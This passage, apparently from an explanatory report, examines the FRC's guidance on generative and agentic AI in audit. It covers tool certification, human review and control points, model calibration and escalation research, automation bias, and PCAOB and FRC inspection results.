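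According to the *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the FRC developed the guidance with a working group that includes eight audit firms, and meant it partly to record good practice it had already seen. The guidance therefore reflects how some firms already work as well as how the regulator would like them to work.

### The four safeguards

Suppose a firm is building a tool that reads customers' emails and reports any dispute that might stop a customer like Encore's from paying.

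Many of the FRC's suggestions concern the tool's design. The firm could have the model first pull out every passage that mentions a complaint, then decide in a separate step which complaints amount to a dispute. A model that does one thing at a time is less likely to lose track of something. The firm could also make the model cite an email for every finding, give it a calculator for arithmetic, and have a simple program reject any output whose totals don't add up. Fixed rules can stop the tool from doing certain things without permission, such as writing to a customer. Somebody also has to control updates, because a new version of the underlying model could suddenly change the tool's behaviour.

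Certification is the firm's internal process for checking that a tool works as intended for a stated use before audit teams rely on it. Under the FRC's approach, firms certify a tool for a particular use, so a tool approved to look for disputes would need separate approval to predict which customers will pay. A firm usually can't inspect the data that a language model's developer trained it on, so tests of the output matter more than they would for ordinary software. The FRC suggests testing ordinary cases, unusual cases and cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence. It also suggests testing a deliberately wide variety of cases, because it is hard to predict where an opaque tool will fail. A firm may need to certify the tool again if a component changes, faults appear or enough time passes.

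Auditors learn from education when a tool is suitable, how to instruct it and how it tends to fail. Governance sets how much freedom they have, such as whether they can write their own prompts. The FRC gives as one reason for stricter rules that reviewers may not reliably spot the tool's errors. If they can't, more reviewing won't help much, and the firm has to restrict how people use the tool.

*FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained*, by the audit software company DataSnipper, summarises a talk by Ramana McConnon, the FRC's head of assurance technology. According to this account, firms most often asked the regulator how much review was enough and how accurate a tool had to be. The FRC gives no fixed number for either. McConnon explained that a firm whose teams will review a tool's output very thoroughly "can probably tolerate a greater degree of errors" when it tests the tool, while a firm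 that plans less review can tolerate fewer. This is sensible, because 95% accuracy might be plenty for a tool that suggests which emails to read but far too low for one that decides whether a $400,000 debt is recoverable.

The trade-off is harder on small firms. McConnon acknowledged that the FRC had written the guidance for people who develop tools, when most firms buy them. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Ian Pay, the institute's head of data analytics, points out that smaller firms don't have the teams of technology and methodology specialists that the guidance refers to. Such a firm can't redesign a tool it bought and may struggle to test it, so most of its confidence in the tool has to come from review, and it may have only a partner and a few staff to do that.

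### Review and oversight

The FRC uses "review" to mean checking a tool's final output, and "oversight" to mean what a person does at control points while an agentic system is still working.

A reviewer must know enough to spot what might be wrong. For some tools, general knowledge of auditing and accounting is enough, though familiarity with the relevant part of the client's business helps, while other tools need a specialist reviewer. Almost any auditor could check a list of Encore's overdue invoices, but if a tool had valued a complicated financial instrument, a reviewer who couldn't value one herself might only be able to confirm that the memo reads well.

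She should check whether the output suits its intended use, whether it is complete, accurate and internally consistent, and whether it fits what she knows about the company. The last check can catch mistakes that aren't visible in the output itself. For example, if the tool reports no disputes at Encore but she remembers the warehouse manager complaining about returned goods, she has a reason to look again.

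The FRC says that a review "may involve forming an independent view", and leaves the firm to decide when. The reviewer might read the source and compare it with the tool's summary, or list the risks herself and compare her list with the tool's. How much review to do depends on how likely errors still are after the other safeguards, whether a review could catch them, and how serious an undetected error would be for the audit. By those criteria, she needs her own view most when the tool may have left something out, because checking the risks it listed won't reveal any it missed.

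The FRC doesn't say whether she should form this view before or after seeing the output. The experiments on automation bias described earlier suggest that the order matters, because somebody who has read a plausible list of six risks may not look for others.

Control points let a person catch an error before later steps rely on it. One can come when an interim result is ready, before the system takes a particular action, or after a set amount of time or work. Suppose Encore's auditor asks a group of agents whether the allowance for bad debts is adequate. At the first control point, she reads their plan and notices that it checks only whether the allowance equals 2% of receivables. She corrects the plan in a minute. If she had seen only the final memo, she might have missed the problem, and fixing it would have meant redoing all the work.

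The agents might also pause before they contact a customer and after they classify the first 50 debts. Errors can spread if there are too few control points, but an auditor who faces too many ends up just clicking "continue". The FRC also counts her decisions among the inputs that can make an output deficient, for example if she authorises the next step without understanding the task or because she trusts the system too much.

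### Board minutes: the auditor still reads everything

In the FRC's first worked example, a language model summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings. Auditors read minutes to learn about the business and to look for signs of risk, such as a lawsuit or a plan to sell a division.

The tool first splits the minutes into numbered passages, so that each point in the summary can cite its source. It summarises each meeting, then searches the whole year's minutes for themes that no single meeting would reveal, and merges the results. Specialists wrote the prompts, which tell the model to include a matter when its relevance is unclear. An auditor who wants to change a prompt can consult a central technical team. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and industries and improves the prompts when it finds faults.

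The auditor must still read the minutes herself. She has to look more closely at the cited passages wherever the summary conflicts with what she knew about the company or affects her assessment of risk. The firm in the example considered whether a more elaborate system could make this reading unnecessary. It doubted that current models could be consistent enough, and judged that having a person read the minutes was a more efficient way to get the confidence it needed. Because a person reads everything, the firm can accept more errors from the tool in testing.

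This is a strong safeguard against omissions, because the auditor sees the source as well as what the model took from it. It is weaker if she reads the summary first, which she probably will, because the summary is meant to direct her to the passages that matter most. Suppose one line in Encore's August minutes records that a director will "speak to the bank about the covenant", a condition of the company's loan, and the summary leaves it out. An auditor who had only the minutes might well stop at that line, but she is more likely to skim past it if she already has a list of the year's 12 important matters. She could read the minutes first and use the summary to check her own reading, but then it would not help her decide where to concentrate.

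### Contracts: nobody checks each score

The second example is the tool described earlier that scores sales contracts for the risk of misstated revenue. The auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold.

The model first extracts passages that may indicate risk. Some count automatically, such as a mention of a refund or a contract that runs longer than a set limit. Others need evaluation, such as whether the company has promised its customer one thing or several, which affects when it can record the revenue. The model evaluates each of these with a separate prompt, and an ordinary calculation then combines the results into a score. Suppose a refund clause is worth 20 points, a long contract 15 and a doubtful set of promises 30, and the threshold is 50. A contract with all three scores 65, so the auditor tests it. If the model wrongly classifies the promises as straightforward,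 the contract scores 35 and the auditor does not test it.

People answer the questions the tool flags as uncertain, and they consider whether the overall result fits what they know of the company. While testing the selected contracts, they are also supposed to watch for signs that the tool has classified contracts badly. But the FRC's example doesn't require anyone to check how the tool classified each contract.

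If a company has 1,000 contracts and 80 score above the threshold, the tool leaves out the other 920. A person sees only the parts of those 920 that the tool flags for human input. In the regulator's own example, a person therefore oversees the process as a whole, but hundreds of individual decisions can go unexamined.

That differs considerably from what many people seem to mean by "human in the loop". Participants in the IAASB's roundtables considered human-in-the-loop oversight non-negotiable. The FRC wrote in *The Financial Reporting Council's report on its supervision of the professional bodies* (2026) that accountability and quality control "remain human responsibilities that cannot be delegated to automated tools". The contract example is compatible with both statements if quality control means control of the process, because people chose the risk indicators, tested the tool and set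 the threshold, even though an auditor didn't look at every conclusion.

The FRC reasonably argues that because nobody corrects the individual scores, the tool's performance in testing should be a good guide to its performance in use. The firm can compare the tool with its other ways of choosing risky contracts, allow for the mistakes it saw in testing, and lower the threshold until it is confident enough, though this means testing more contracts.

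The argument works only as far as the client's contracts resemble those in the tests. The firm's criteria for when teams may use the tool help with this. A team could also test the assumption directly by reading some of the contracts that scored low. If it picked 60 of the 920 at random and found that the tool had scored all of them correctly, it could be about 95% confident that the tool had misread fewer than 5% of the 920. The FRC's example doesn't include such a sample, although other procedures on the same revenue might provide similar evidence.

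### Does the model know when it is unsure?

The FRC expects escalation to reduce errors where a judgement is difficult or where the model "is aware that it lacks" some expertise or information. So the safeguard depends on calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, about 90 of them are right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set out when a model ought to hand a decision over. It should do so when the chance of a mistake multiplied by the cost of a mistake is greater than the cost of asking a person:

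escalate if the chance of being right < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake)

Suppose it costs $25 to have an auditor check a clause, and a misread clause costs $500 on average. The model should then escalate a clause whenever its chance of being right is below 95%. If the model estimates that chance at 97% when it is really 90%, it will not escalate, and the expected cost will be $50 (10% of $500), twice the cost of the auditor's check.

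The researchers tested eight models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan and whether people would call a comment toxic. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for the case, then asked it to choose whether to act on its own prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half its decisions when the rule was about 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so even at 91%. A firm that swapped one for the other to save money could greatly change the number of questions its auditors receive, even if it kept the same instructions.

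DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then withheld the accuracy figure and estimated the accuracy implied by each model's behaviour. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, acting as though it was right 80% of the time when it was right 78% of the time. But its implied accuracy was as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. A contract tool with the same problem could look well calibrated on average while constantly referring refund clauses to a human and almost never referring questions about the timing of revenue.

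GPT-5-mini's share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65% to 87% when it did more reasoning and was told that a mistake cost four times as much as asking. Further training raised the share for another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to nearly 100%, even on a kind of decision it hadn't trained on. However, each prompt gave that model an accuracy figure, so it only had to apply the formula. In a real audit, a sales contract wouldn't state how likely the model is to misread it. When the prompts left out the figure, the model made up its own, and its share fell to about 84%.

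The models in that experiment were mostly small, and stronger ones may judge their own accuracy better. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated how sure they were.

The researchers scored each answer by the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, so a model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and one of the newest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had the worst score at 0.367.

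Some models can therefore match a person at this, but a firm can't assume that a recent model will. The score also improves with more correct answers, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. The questions, which included naming the fifth word of a chapter in a *Harry Potter* novel, have little in common with questions about contract clauses.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a study whose researchers registered their plan in advance, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, and underconfident on easy ones. If that holds for contracts, the tool will refer easy clauses to the auditor that it could have handled, and decide hard ones without review.

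A strong recent model can be badly wrong about its own limits. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematics problems that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. It put its average chance at 61.7% but settled 10.3%. This is an extreme case, because research mathematics is much harder than reading contracts, and a model that picks its own problems will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated.

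The task most like contract scoring is in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), in which a language model decided whether medical papers belonged in a review of the evidence. If the model's answer contained hedging language, the model assessed the paper again with additional information. This happened for 22% of papers on average, and the model never changed its decision. That is a reason not to rely on the model to recheck its own uncertain answers, but it isn't evidence against escalating them to people, since a human might have changed some of the decisions. Across the eight reviews in the study, the amount of hedging also didn't track how many papers a separate statistical model found ambiguous, though eight reviews are too few to conclude much.

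A firm doesn't have to rely on a model's stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain a fairly accurate internal signal of whether they are right, which their stated confidence barely reflects. When the researchers adjusted the stated confidence to match this signal, calibration improved four- to sevenfold. This requires access to the model's internals, which commercial developers often don't provide. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) instead trains a second model to predict whether the first one's answer is correct. An audit firm could try this with the results of its own certification tests.

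The firm in the FRC's example tests escalation by giving the tool some intentionally ambiguous contracts. That is worth doing, but the model is fairly likely to escalate a contract that the testers recognise as ambiguous. The more dangerous clause looks ordinary, and the model misreads it without escalating it. The firm would learn more by measuring what share of all the tool's mistakes in testing were escalated. If the tool made 50 mistakes and escalated 40, escalation is a real safeguard, but if it escalated about five, the auditors will rarely see the errors that matter. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that the escalation rate doesn't show what happens to the escalated cases. The firm also has to measure whether the person who answers gets them right.

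### A better tool and a less watchful reviewer

Reviewers tend to check less carefully when a tool rarely makes mistakes. This weakens the case for using more of one safeguard to justify less of another, because that approach works best when changing one safeguard doesn't affect the others.

In a hypothetical example with made-up percentages, a tool gets 4% of its outputs wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors. The firm then buys a better tool that gets only 2% wrong. The reviewer finds so little to correct that her attention slips, and she catches only 30% of the errors. The example assumes that she never changes a correct output to a wrong one.

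| Per 1,000 outputs | First tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 40 | 20 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 28 | 6 |
| Still wrong after review | 12 (1.2%) | 14 (1.4%) |

The better tool makes half as many errors as before, but slightly more errors reach the audit file. The reviewer would have to catch at least 40% of the better tool's errors to prevent that increase.

The firm would probably believe the opposite. Its reviewers used to correct 28 outputs in 1,000 and now correct six, which looks like a large improvement. If the firm assumed that they still caught 70% of the errors, it would conclude that the tool got about nine outputs wrong and that fewer than three errors remained, when there were actually 14.

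This isn't a reason to keep a worse tool. If the reviewer stopped paying attention altogether, the first tool would leave 40 errors and the better one 20. The firm might also decide that 14 errors are acceptable, deliberately cut review from 70% to 30%, and use the hours it saves on something more valuable. The danger is an unplanned drop in vigilance, because the firm would still be counting on the 70%.

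Daniel Clark, who chairs the board of ICAEW's technology faculty, told ICAEW he was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph". That is a little harsh, because the FRC also mentions it in the passages on review and control points and in the example about board minutes. But each mention is brief, and the FRC treats the bias mainly as something for staff to know about. It doesn't ask firms to estimate how far a better tool will lower the reviewers' catch rate, the number the trade-off depends on.

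### Do firms measure any of this?

In 2024 the FRC asked the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) how they certified their automated tools. All six had a process for approving tools before release, and tested whether a tool worked as intended and produced reliable outputs. But the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact" of the tools after release.

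The firms mostly monitored how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. They generally had no performance targets. One firm reported usage against targets for certain important tools, but a firm could meet a usage target while its audits got worse. Firms that didn't measure a tool's effect on audit quality are unlikely to have known how many of its errors their reviewers missed.

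Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the certification template, though others said they covered them in training or guidance. Firms usually recertified a tool only when it changed, and generally relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice when this was necessary. One firm required recertification at least every three years, which may be fine for a fixed script but is very long for a tool built on a language model. Some firms ran their pilots on lower-risk audits, which protects the public during the pilot but provides less evidence about how the tool performs on difficult clients.

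These findings are more than two years old, and the FRC warned that the firms' processes might have changed since. At the time, the firms used generative AI only for things like chatbots, not to gather audit evidence, and were planning to update their certification for AI. At roundtables in late 2025, the IAASB heard that firms were adopting continuous monitoring, different levels of certification for different tools, and procedures for escalating odd behaviour, but that practice varied significantly between firms. This is encouraging, but having a monitoring process is different from knowing what it found. The Centre for Public Interest Audit (CPIA) makes the same distinction about audit quality in general, arguing that firms should be able to show that their actions have improved audits, not just that they have introduced new guidance, training or controls.

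Better evidence may come from the FRC, which planned to review the use of generative AI at the eight largest UK firms later in 2026 and share the findings, according to DataSnipper. Ordinary inspections take longer to cover these tools because they run about a year behind the audits and most early uses of generative AI were for office tasks.

A firm could measure its reviewers' catch rate without waiting for a regulator, again by planting known errors. If it planted 50 in AI-prepared workpapers, a team that catches 70% would find about 35 and one that catches 30% would find about 15, a difference far too large to be chance. The firm would have to repeat the test after each major upgrade, because upgrades change how reviewers behave. Reviewers might also be more careful if they knew it was a test, so the result would probably overstate their usual catch rate.

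### The reviewer's hours

Review takes time that somebody has to pay for. If Encore's board produced 180 pages of minutes and an auditor needs two minutes a page, reading them takes six hours. If she follows the FRC's example, an AI summary saves none of that time, and checking the summary adds a little more. The intended benefit is a better risk assessment. But a firm that bought the tool to save money will be tempted to allow only three hours. With three hours and a good summary, she will read half the pages or read all of them badly, and she can still sign the same form saying she has reviewed the minutes.

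Escalation takes up the audit team's time. If the contract tool escalated about 22% of 1,000 contracts, the rate at which the model hedged in the study of medical papers, the team would have 220 questions to answer. At 15 minutes each, they would take 55 hours. If the budget allows only 20 hours, the team has about five minutes for each question. The firm could instead set the tool to escalate less often, which would save time but leave more of its doubtful decisions unexamined.

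A team with 20 hours would do better to choose which questions to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) studies how to allocate a limited amount of reviewing to reduce the amount of wrong information left unchecked. In an audit, the size of a possible error matters as well as its likelihood. A 10% chance of misreading a $2 million contract puts $200,000 of revenue in doubt on average, compared with $2,500 for a 50% chance of misreading a $5,000 contract. A tool that ranked its questions only by the chance of error would put the small contract first.

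Some decisions are safer if the firm makes them, rather than an audit team that is short of time. In the FRC's contract example, the firm sets the score threshold centrally, so a team that is running late can't raise it to have fewer contracts to test. Firms could protect reviewing time similarly by setting a minimum number of review hours for each tool when they certify it.

McConnon expects that within a few years the amount of human review could be very different from what the FRC now expects, although he doesn't think the profession is there yet. Until then, a company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its audit, can ask how the work will be done. The CPIA recommends that committees use firm-wide figures on workload and partner involvement, but also ask whether their own audit team has the capacity and expertise it needs. They could ask how many hours the team has set aside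 to check its AI tools' output. The committee often negotiates the fee, so if it wants a discount because AI makes the audit cheaper, it should find out whether the discount would reduce those hours.

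## Are audits with more human judgement better audits?

The professional bodies want people to keep exercising judgement over what AI produces. That improves audits only if people remove more mistakes than they add, and the record of human auditors gives some reason to doubt that they do. Inspectors regularly find that auditors signed opinions without enough evidence, in many cases because they judged poorly. If AI would have done better in those cases, a rule that requires human judgement allows mistakes that AI would have avoided.

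### What inspectors find

The PCAOB's most serious finding is that an auditor signed an opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence for it. The opinion may be on the accounts or on the company's controls over financial reporting, which many American audits also cover. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the results that the regulator published in August.

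| Firm | Audits inspected in 2025 | With serious deficiencies | Rate in 2025 | 2024 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 3 | 5% | 14% | 21% |
| EY | 64 | 3 | 5% | 28% | 37% |
| PwC | 64 | 6 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| KPMG | 64 | 8 | 13% | 20% | 26% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 9 | 33% | 48% | 54% |
| BDO | 29 | 10 | 34% | 60% | 86% |

For the Big Four together, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

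In the UK, the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers 116 inspected audits. The inspectors rated 79% of them as good or needing only limited improvements. The six largest firms reached that standard in 83% of their inspected audits and the other firms in 46%, though the second figure is based on only 13 audits. Across all firms, three audits needed significant improvements, compared with ten the year before.

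The individual cases vary a great deal. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), a Deloitte team tested one business unit's revenue with too small a sample. An EY team audited a company that had recorded no tax on its foreign subsidiaries' earnings because it planned to leave the money abroad indefinitely. The team tested that plan only by asking management, the PCAOB (2026) found. A PwC team, auditing a company for the first time, failed to notice that the company had wrongly classified convertible debt as a long-term liability. The company later concluded that this was a material misstatement and restated its accounts, according to the PCAOB (2026).

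Software could easily have tested more of the revenue at Deloitte's client. A language model that could apply the accounting rules might also have flagged the classification of the debt.

The British results are more difficult to reconcile with the view that judgement is the human auditor's strength. Inspectors found problems in 49% of the audits where they examined impairment, the question of whether an asset has lost value and the company should write it down. Most often, the auditors had not properly evaluated or challenged management's assumptions. When firms investigated why their audits had fallen short, they commonly found that staff had relied on the previous year's work, shown confirmation bias, or involved senior colleagues too late. Impairment is hard to judge, and a machine might do no better, but having an experienced person involved doesn't guarantee a good judgement.

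### Why these are not error rates

The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because it thinks they carry a high risk of misstatement or have other risky features, so an 8% deficiency rate doesn't mean that 8% of Big Four opinions are wrong. At each Big Four firm in 2025, it picked 48 audits by risk and 12 at random. A specialist team picked another four to look at current topics, such as work that firms send to offshore centres. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) explains that the audits selected aren't a representative sample of the firm's audits.

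At most one of the 20 deficient Big Four audits was among the 48 picked at random. The deficiency rate for a typical Big Four audit may therefore be well below 8%, although with a sample of only 48 it could still be almost 10%.

Inspectors also examine only parts of each audit, usually the difficult ones, so they can miss deficiencies elsewhere. A deficiency is a flaw in the auditor's evidence, not necessarily in the company's accounts. If a team tests too few sales, the audit is deficient even if the accounts are correct. A team can also do everything the standards require and still miss a clever fraud. The PCAOB often can't tell whether a company's accounts are wrong, because it sees the auditor's file and the public disclosures but not the company's own books.

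The FRC chooses audits differently, based on risk and the company's importance to the market. This year it added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms, and found no significant difference in quality between these and the high-risk audits. It also defines its grades differently from the PCAOB, so a British rate of 21% and an American rate of 8% can't show which country has better auditors.

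We don't know what share of material misstatements human auditors miss, and we would need that figure to compare them with AI. Inspection results don't provide it. They show that human audits often fall below the required standard, so a human audit isn't automatically safe, but they don't show that AI would miss less.

### Better audits or gentler inspections?

The American improvement is so large that one critic doubts it. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's rate to between 14% and 17%. The rate fell to 8%, and the article puts the chance that random variation caused this at one in 14,000. The critic suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient, but admits that this theory is speculative. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the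 PCAOB, has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and firms can challenge draft findings in private. The PCAOB published a staff study of the improvement in 2025, but nothing similar this year.

One innocent explanation is that the PCAOB chose easier audits to inspect. The inspection reports allow a partial check of this, and the table adds up their figures for the Big Four.

| Inspection year | Deficient among audits picked by risk | Deficient among random and specialist-team picks |
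|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| 2024 | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The rate fell just as clearly among the audits that the PCAOB did not pick by risk, so a change in how it judges risk can't be the whole explanation. That leaves better audits, more lenient inspectors, or inspectors who looked at easier parts of each audit. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the PCAOB found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits it inspected in 2025. The PCAOB still finds problems, then, but the leniency suspected in the article is towards the largest firms.

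Results outside the United States also don't settle whether audits with more human judgement are better. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators around the world found at least one problem in 35% of the audits they inspected at the six largest networks, up from 26% in 2022.

EY attributes its fall from 28% to 5% to a $1 billion investment in technology and people. *AI* (2026), a post for corporate lawyers, quotes the firm as including "expanded use of AI and advanced analytics" in that investment. If EY is right, this would be the best recent evidence that AI improves audits. But the firm also credits training and a shift of its teams' time towards the areas that need most judgement, so by its own account, better use of human judgement was part of the improvement. The inspected audits were mostly of accounts for 2024, before EY and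 KPMG announced the agents described earlier. Deloitte also reached 5% and BDO's rate fell by more percentage points than EY's, but the inspection results don't show how much of any firm's improvement came from AI.

### AI investment and restatements, 2010 to 2019

The largest study of the question predates language models. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, searched more than 310,000 employees' CVs to count the AI specialists at the 36 largest American audit firms. They then looked at how often those firms' clients had to correct accounts they had already published. Such a correction, called a restatement, is one of the more reliable signs that an audit missed something.

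Firms whose share of AI specialists had grown more over the previous three years had fewer restatements. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between firms, was associated with a 5 percentage point lower chance of a restatement, a reduction of about a third from the average of 14%. For material restatements, the chance was 1.4 points lower, compared with an average of about 3%.

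Those are very large effects for a difference of one standard deviation, which was only 0.07% of the workforce, or seven people in 10,000. They are possible, because a central team can build tools that thousands of auditors use. But firms that hired AI specialists early may also have been better managed. Fedyk and colleagues allowed for clients' size, finances and industry, and for whether the auditor was one of the Big Four. The result also held when they accounted for the firms' hiring of software engineers and data analysts. That makes general enthusiasm for technology a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out better management.

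Restatements have a weakness too, because they count only the errors that somebody later discovered. The researchers found no significant link between AI and other signs of audit quality, such as unusual accounting adjustments and mistaken opinions on whether a company would survive.

The study also found that firms that invested in AI came to employ fewer accountants. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI specialists predicted 7.1% fewer accounting staff four years later, and 11.8% fewer juniors. The number of managers and partners did not fall significantly. So fewer restatements went with fewer staff, but the firms kept the people who make most of the difficult judgements. In interviews, audit partners described AI as a way to free staff for high-risk areas. The study supports using AI for routine analysis, but it can't show what would happen if AI made the final judgements.

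Fedyk and colleagues measured clients' AI hiring separately and found that the reduction in restatements came entirely from the auditors' AI. The separate measurement matters because companies have also been automating their own accounting, which could reduce restatements too. Ashraf (2024), in *Does automation improve financial reporting?*, found evidence that this automation improves companies' reporting.

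### Accountants who use generative AI

Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie studied a newer technology, generative AI, in bookkeeping rather than auditing. Working with a firm that sells AI accounting software, they surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized companies. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants who used the software moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. They also closed the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers were 12% more detailed.

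The headline result was that AI users supported 55% more clients a week, but CFO Brew (2025) notes that the overall number of unique clients did not differ significantly. The users may therefore have dealt with the same clients more often, which is still useful, rather than serving more clients.

*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2025) measures detail by the number of different accounts in the ledger. Splitting "office costs" into rent, software and cleaning gives a manager more information, but only if each payment is recorded in the right category. Finer categories also create more ways to misclassify a payment.

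Choi and Xie (2025) acknowledge in *Human + AI in Accounting* that accountants who adopt AI early may be better organised to begin with, and that the companies in the field data had chosen to use it. Nearly everyone in the survey used the partner firm's software, so the sample provides little evidence about accountants who had tried such software and given it up.

The AI software attaches a confidence score to each suggestion, and experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low. But accountants in general tended to accept the suggestions even on uncertain transactions. If auditors behave the same way, the benefit of human judgement depends a great deal on how experienced the auditor is.

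### When a tool that makes mistakes lowers audit risk

The FRC makes the most careful case for accepting AI errors. It says that a tool that sometimes fails may be acceptable if the expected audit risk is still lower than with the alternatives.

The audit risk formula shows how many mistakes this would permit. In the earlier Encore example, audit risk was half of detection risk (5% and 10%). Suppose a new tool would miss only 2% of misstatements when its output is sound. When its output is deficient, assume the worst, that the team misses the misstatement every time. Then:

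detection risk = share of deficient outputs + (share of sound outputs × 2%)

| Deficient outputs | Detection risk | Audit risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| 8.2% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 5.9% |

The tool can fail about one time in 12 and still match the present audit. If reviewers catch 60% of the deficient outputs, it can fail about one time in five. A firm that rejected every tool with a known error rate could therefore end up with worse audits.

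Detection risk depends on the share of deficient outputs among companies whose accounts are misstated. The tool might fail on 5% of all companies but on 20% of those with misstatements, because dishonest managers prepare documents to deceive it. Detection risk would then be 21.6% and audit risk 10.8%, more than double the present level. Human auditors face dishonest managers too, so a fair comparison would measure both methods on companies with misstated accounts.

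The argument is sound, but a firm that wants to rely on it needs to know how many misstatements its people miss now. Without that number, the firm could use the argument to justify almost any tool. If it guesses 10% and the truth is 4%, a tool with 5% deficient outputs would seem better than its people but make the audit worse.

### Questioning managers who may be lying

Reading documents accurately is only part of an audit. An auditor also asks managers to explain the figures, and some managers lie. She can notice that a finance director avoids a question, ask the warehouse manager the same question, and visit the warehouse to see whether the stock is there.

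That is a good reason to doubt tests that use only documents, but it is less clear that people are good at this part of the job. The EY team asked management about its plans for foreign earnings and treated the answer as sufficient. The value of an interview often depends on what the auditor checks afterwards, and a machine with access to the company's contracts, emails and bank records might do that checking more thoroughly.

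This argument would still hold if a machine were better only at reading documents, but not if it also asked better questions, obtained evidence from outside the company and caught more lies. Somebody might still have to visit the warehouse, but that person could be following the machine's instructions.

### Failures that are rare, shared and hard to see

A tool can miss few misstatements on average and still be dangerous if the misses come all at once. Suppose 200 companies in a country publish materially misstated accounts each year, and auditors miss 5% of them. If the misses are independent, there are about ten a year and almost never more than 20. But if every auditor uses the same model, a weakness in it could lead them to miss none in 19 years out of 20 and all 200 in the other. Expected audit risk, the FRC's test, is the same in both cases. A regulator might reasonably prefer ten scattered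 failures a year to a collapse of confidence in every audit at once.

Rare failures are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 1% of misstatements, a firm would have to test it on about 300 misstatements, and the tool would have to catch every one. If 3% of audits involved a material misstatement, close to the rate of material restatements in the study by Fedyk and colleagues, the firm would need about 10,000 real audits to find that many. Testing with planted errors is quicker, but they may not resemble the frauds that managers invent.

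A more accurate model weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because a model that fails less often could still fail everywhere at once. However, the objection doesn't show that a human has to check the model, since a differently built model might be able to do that. People also share weaknesses. The FRC found that audit teams across the market relied on the previous year's file, which can carry over that year's mistakes.

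### Staking a licence on the opinion

The argument that depends least on accuracy is about the signature. An opinion may be worth more to readers because the partner could lose her career over it. In an invented example, refusing to sign would cost a partner $50,000 in lost income. If she signs accounts that turn out to be misstated, there is a 50% chance that the regulator finds her at fault and she loses $2 million. On these numbers, signing is worth it only if she thinks the chance of a misstatement is below 5%:

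5% × 50% × $2 million = $50,000

So readers can infer from her signature that someone with inside knowledge thinks the chance of misstatement is low enough to risk her career. If she could lose only $200,000, signing would be worth it up to a 50% chance of misstatement, and readers would learn very little from her signature. They can't draw the same inference from a machine's approval, because a machine has no career to lose.

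The partner's personal stake is a reason to have a human sign the audit, with the freedom to refuse, however accurate the machine becomes. It doesn't justify more human judgement in the underlying work, because she risks her licence whoever gathered the evidence. If the machine is more accurate than she is, the best way to protect her licence is to follow it. If she can't tell when the machine is wrong, the threat of losing her licence may make her reluctant to sign, but it can't make her better at spotting errors.

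Readers could also get some of the same reassurance if a firm promised to compensate investors for a bad audit, or if an independent body published the machine's error rate. But neither fully replaces a partner who can examine a particular company and refuse to approve its accounts.

Another reason to keep people, however accurate AI becomes, is that some audit questions have no right answer. At F plc, the manufacturer whose year-end debt figure was correct but unusually low, the partner had to decide whether it would mislead readers. A model could predict what most investors or partners would think, but people would still have to decide whose view should count and how much misleading is too much. Standard setters could settle some of these questions in advance, so this reason applies to only a small number of judgements, though many of them are important.

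### Who benefits from each answer

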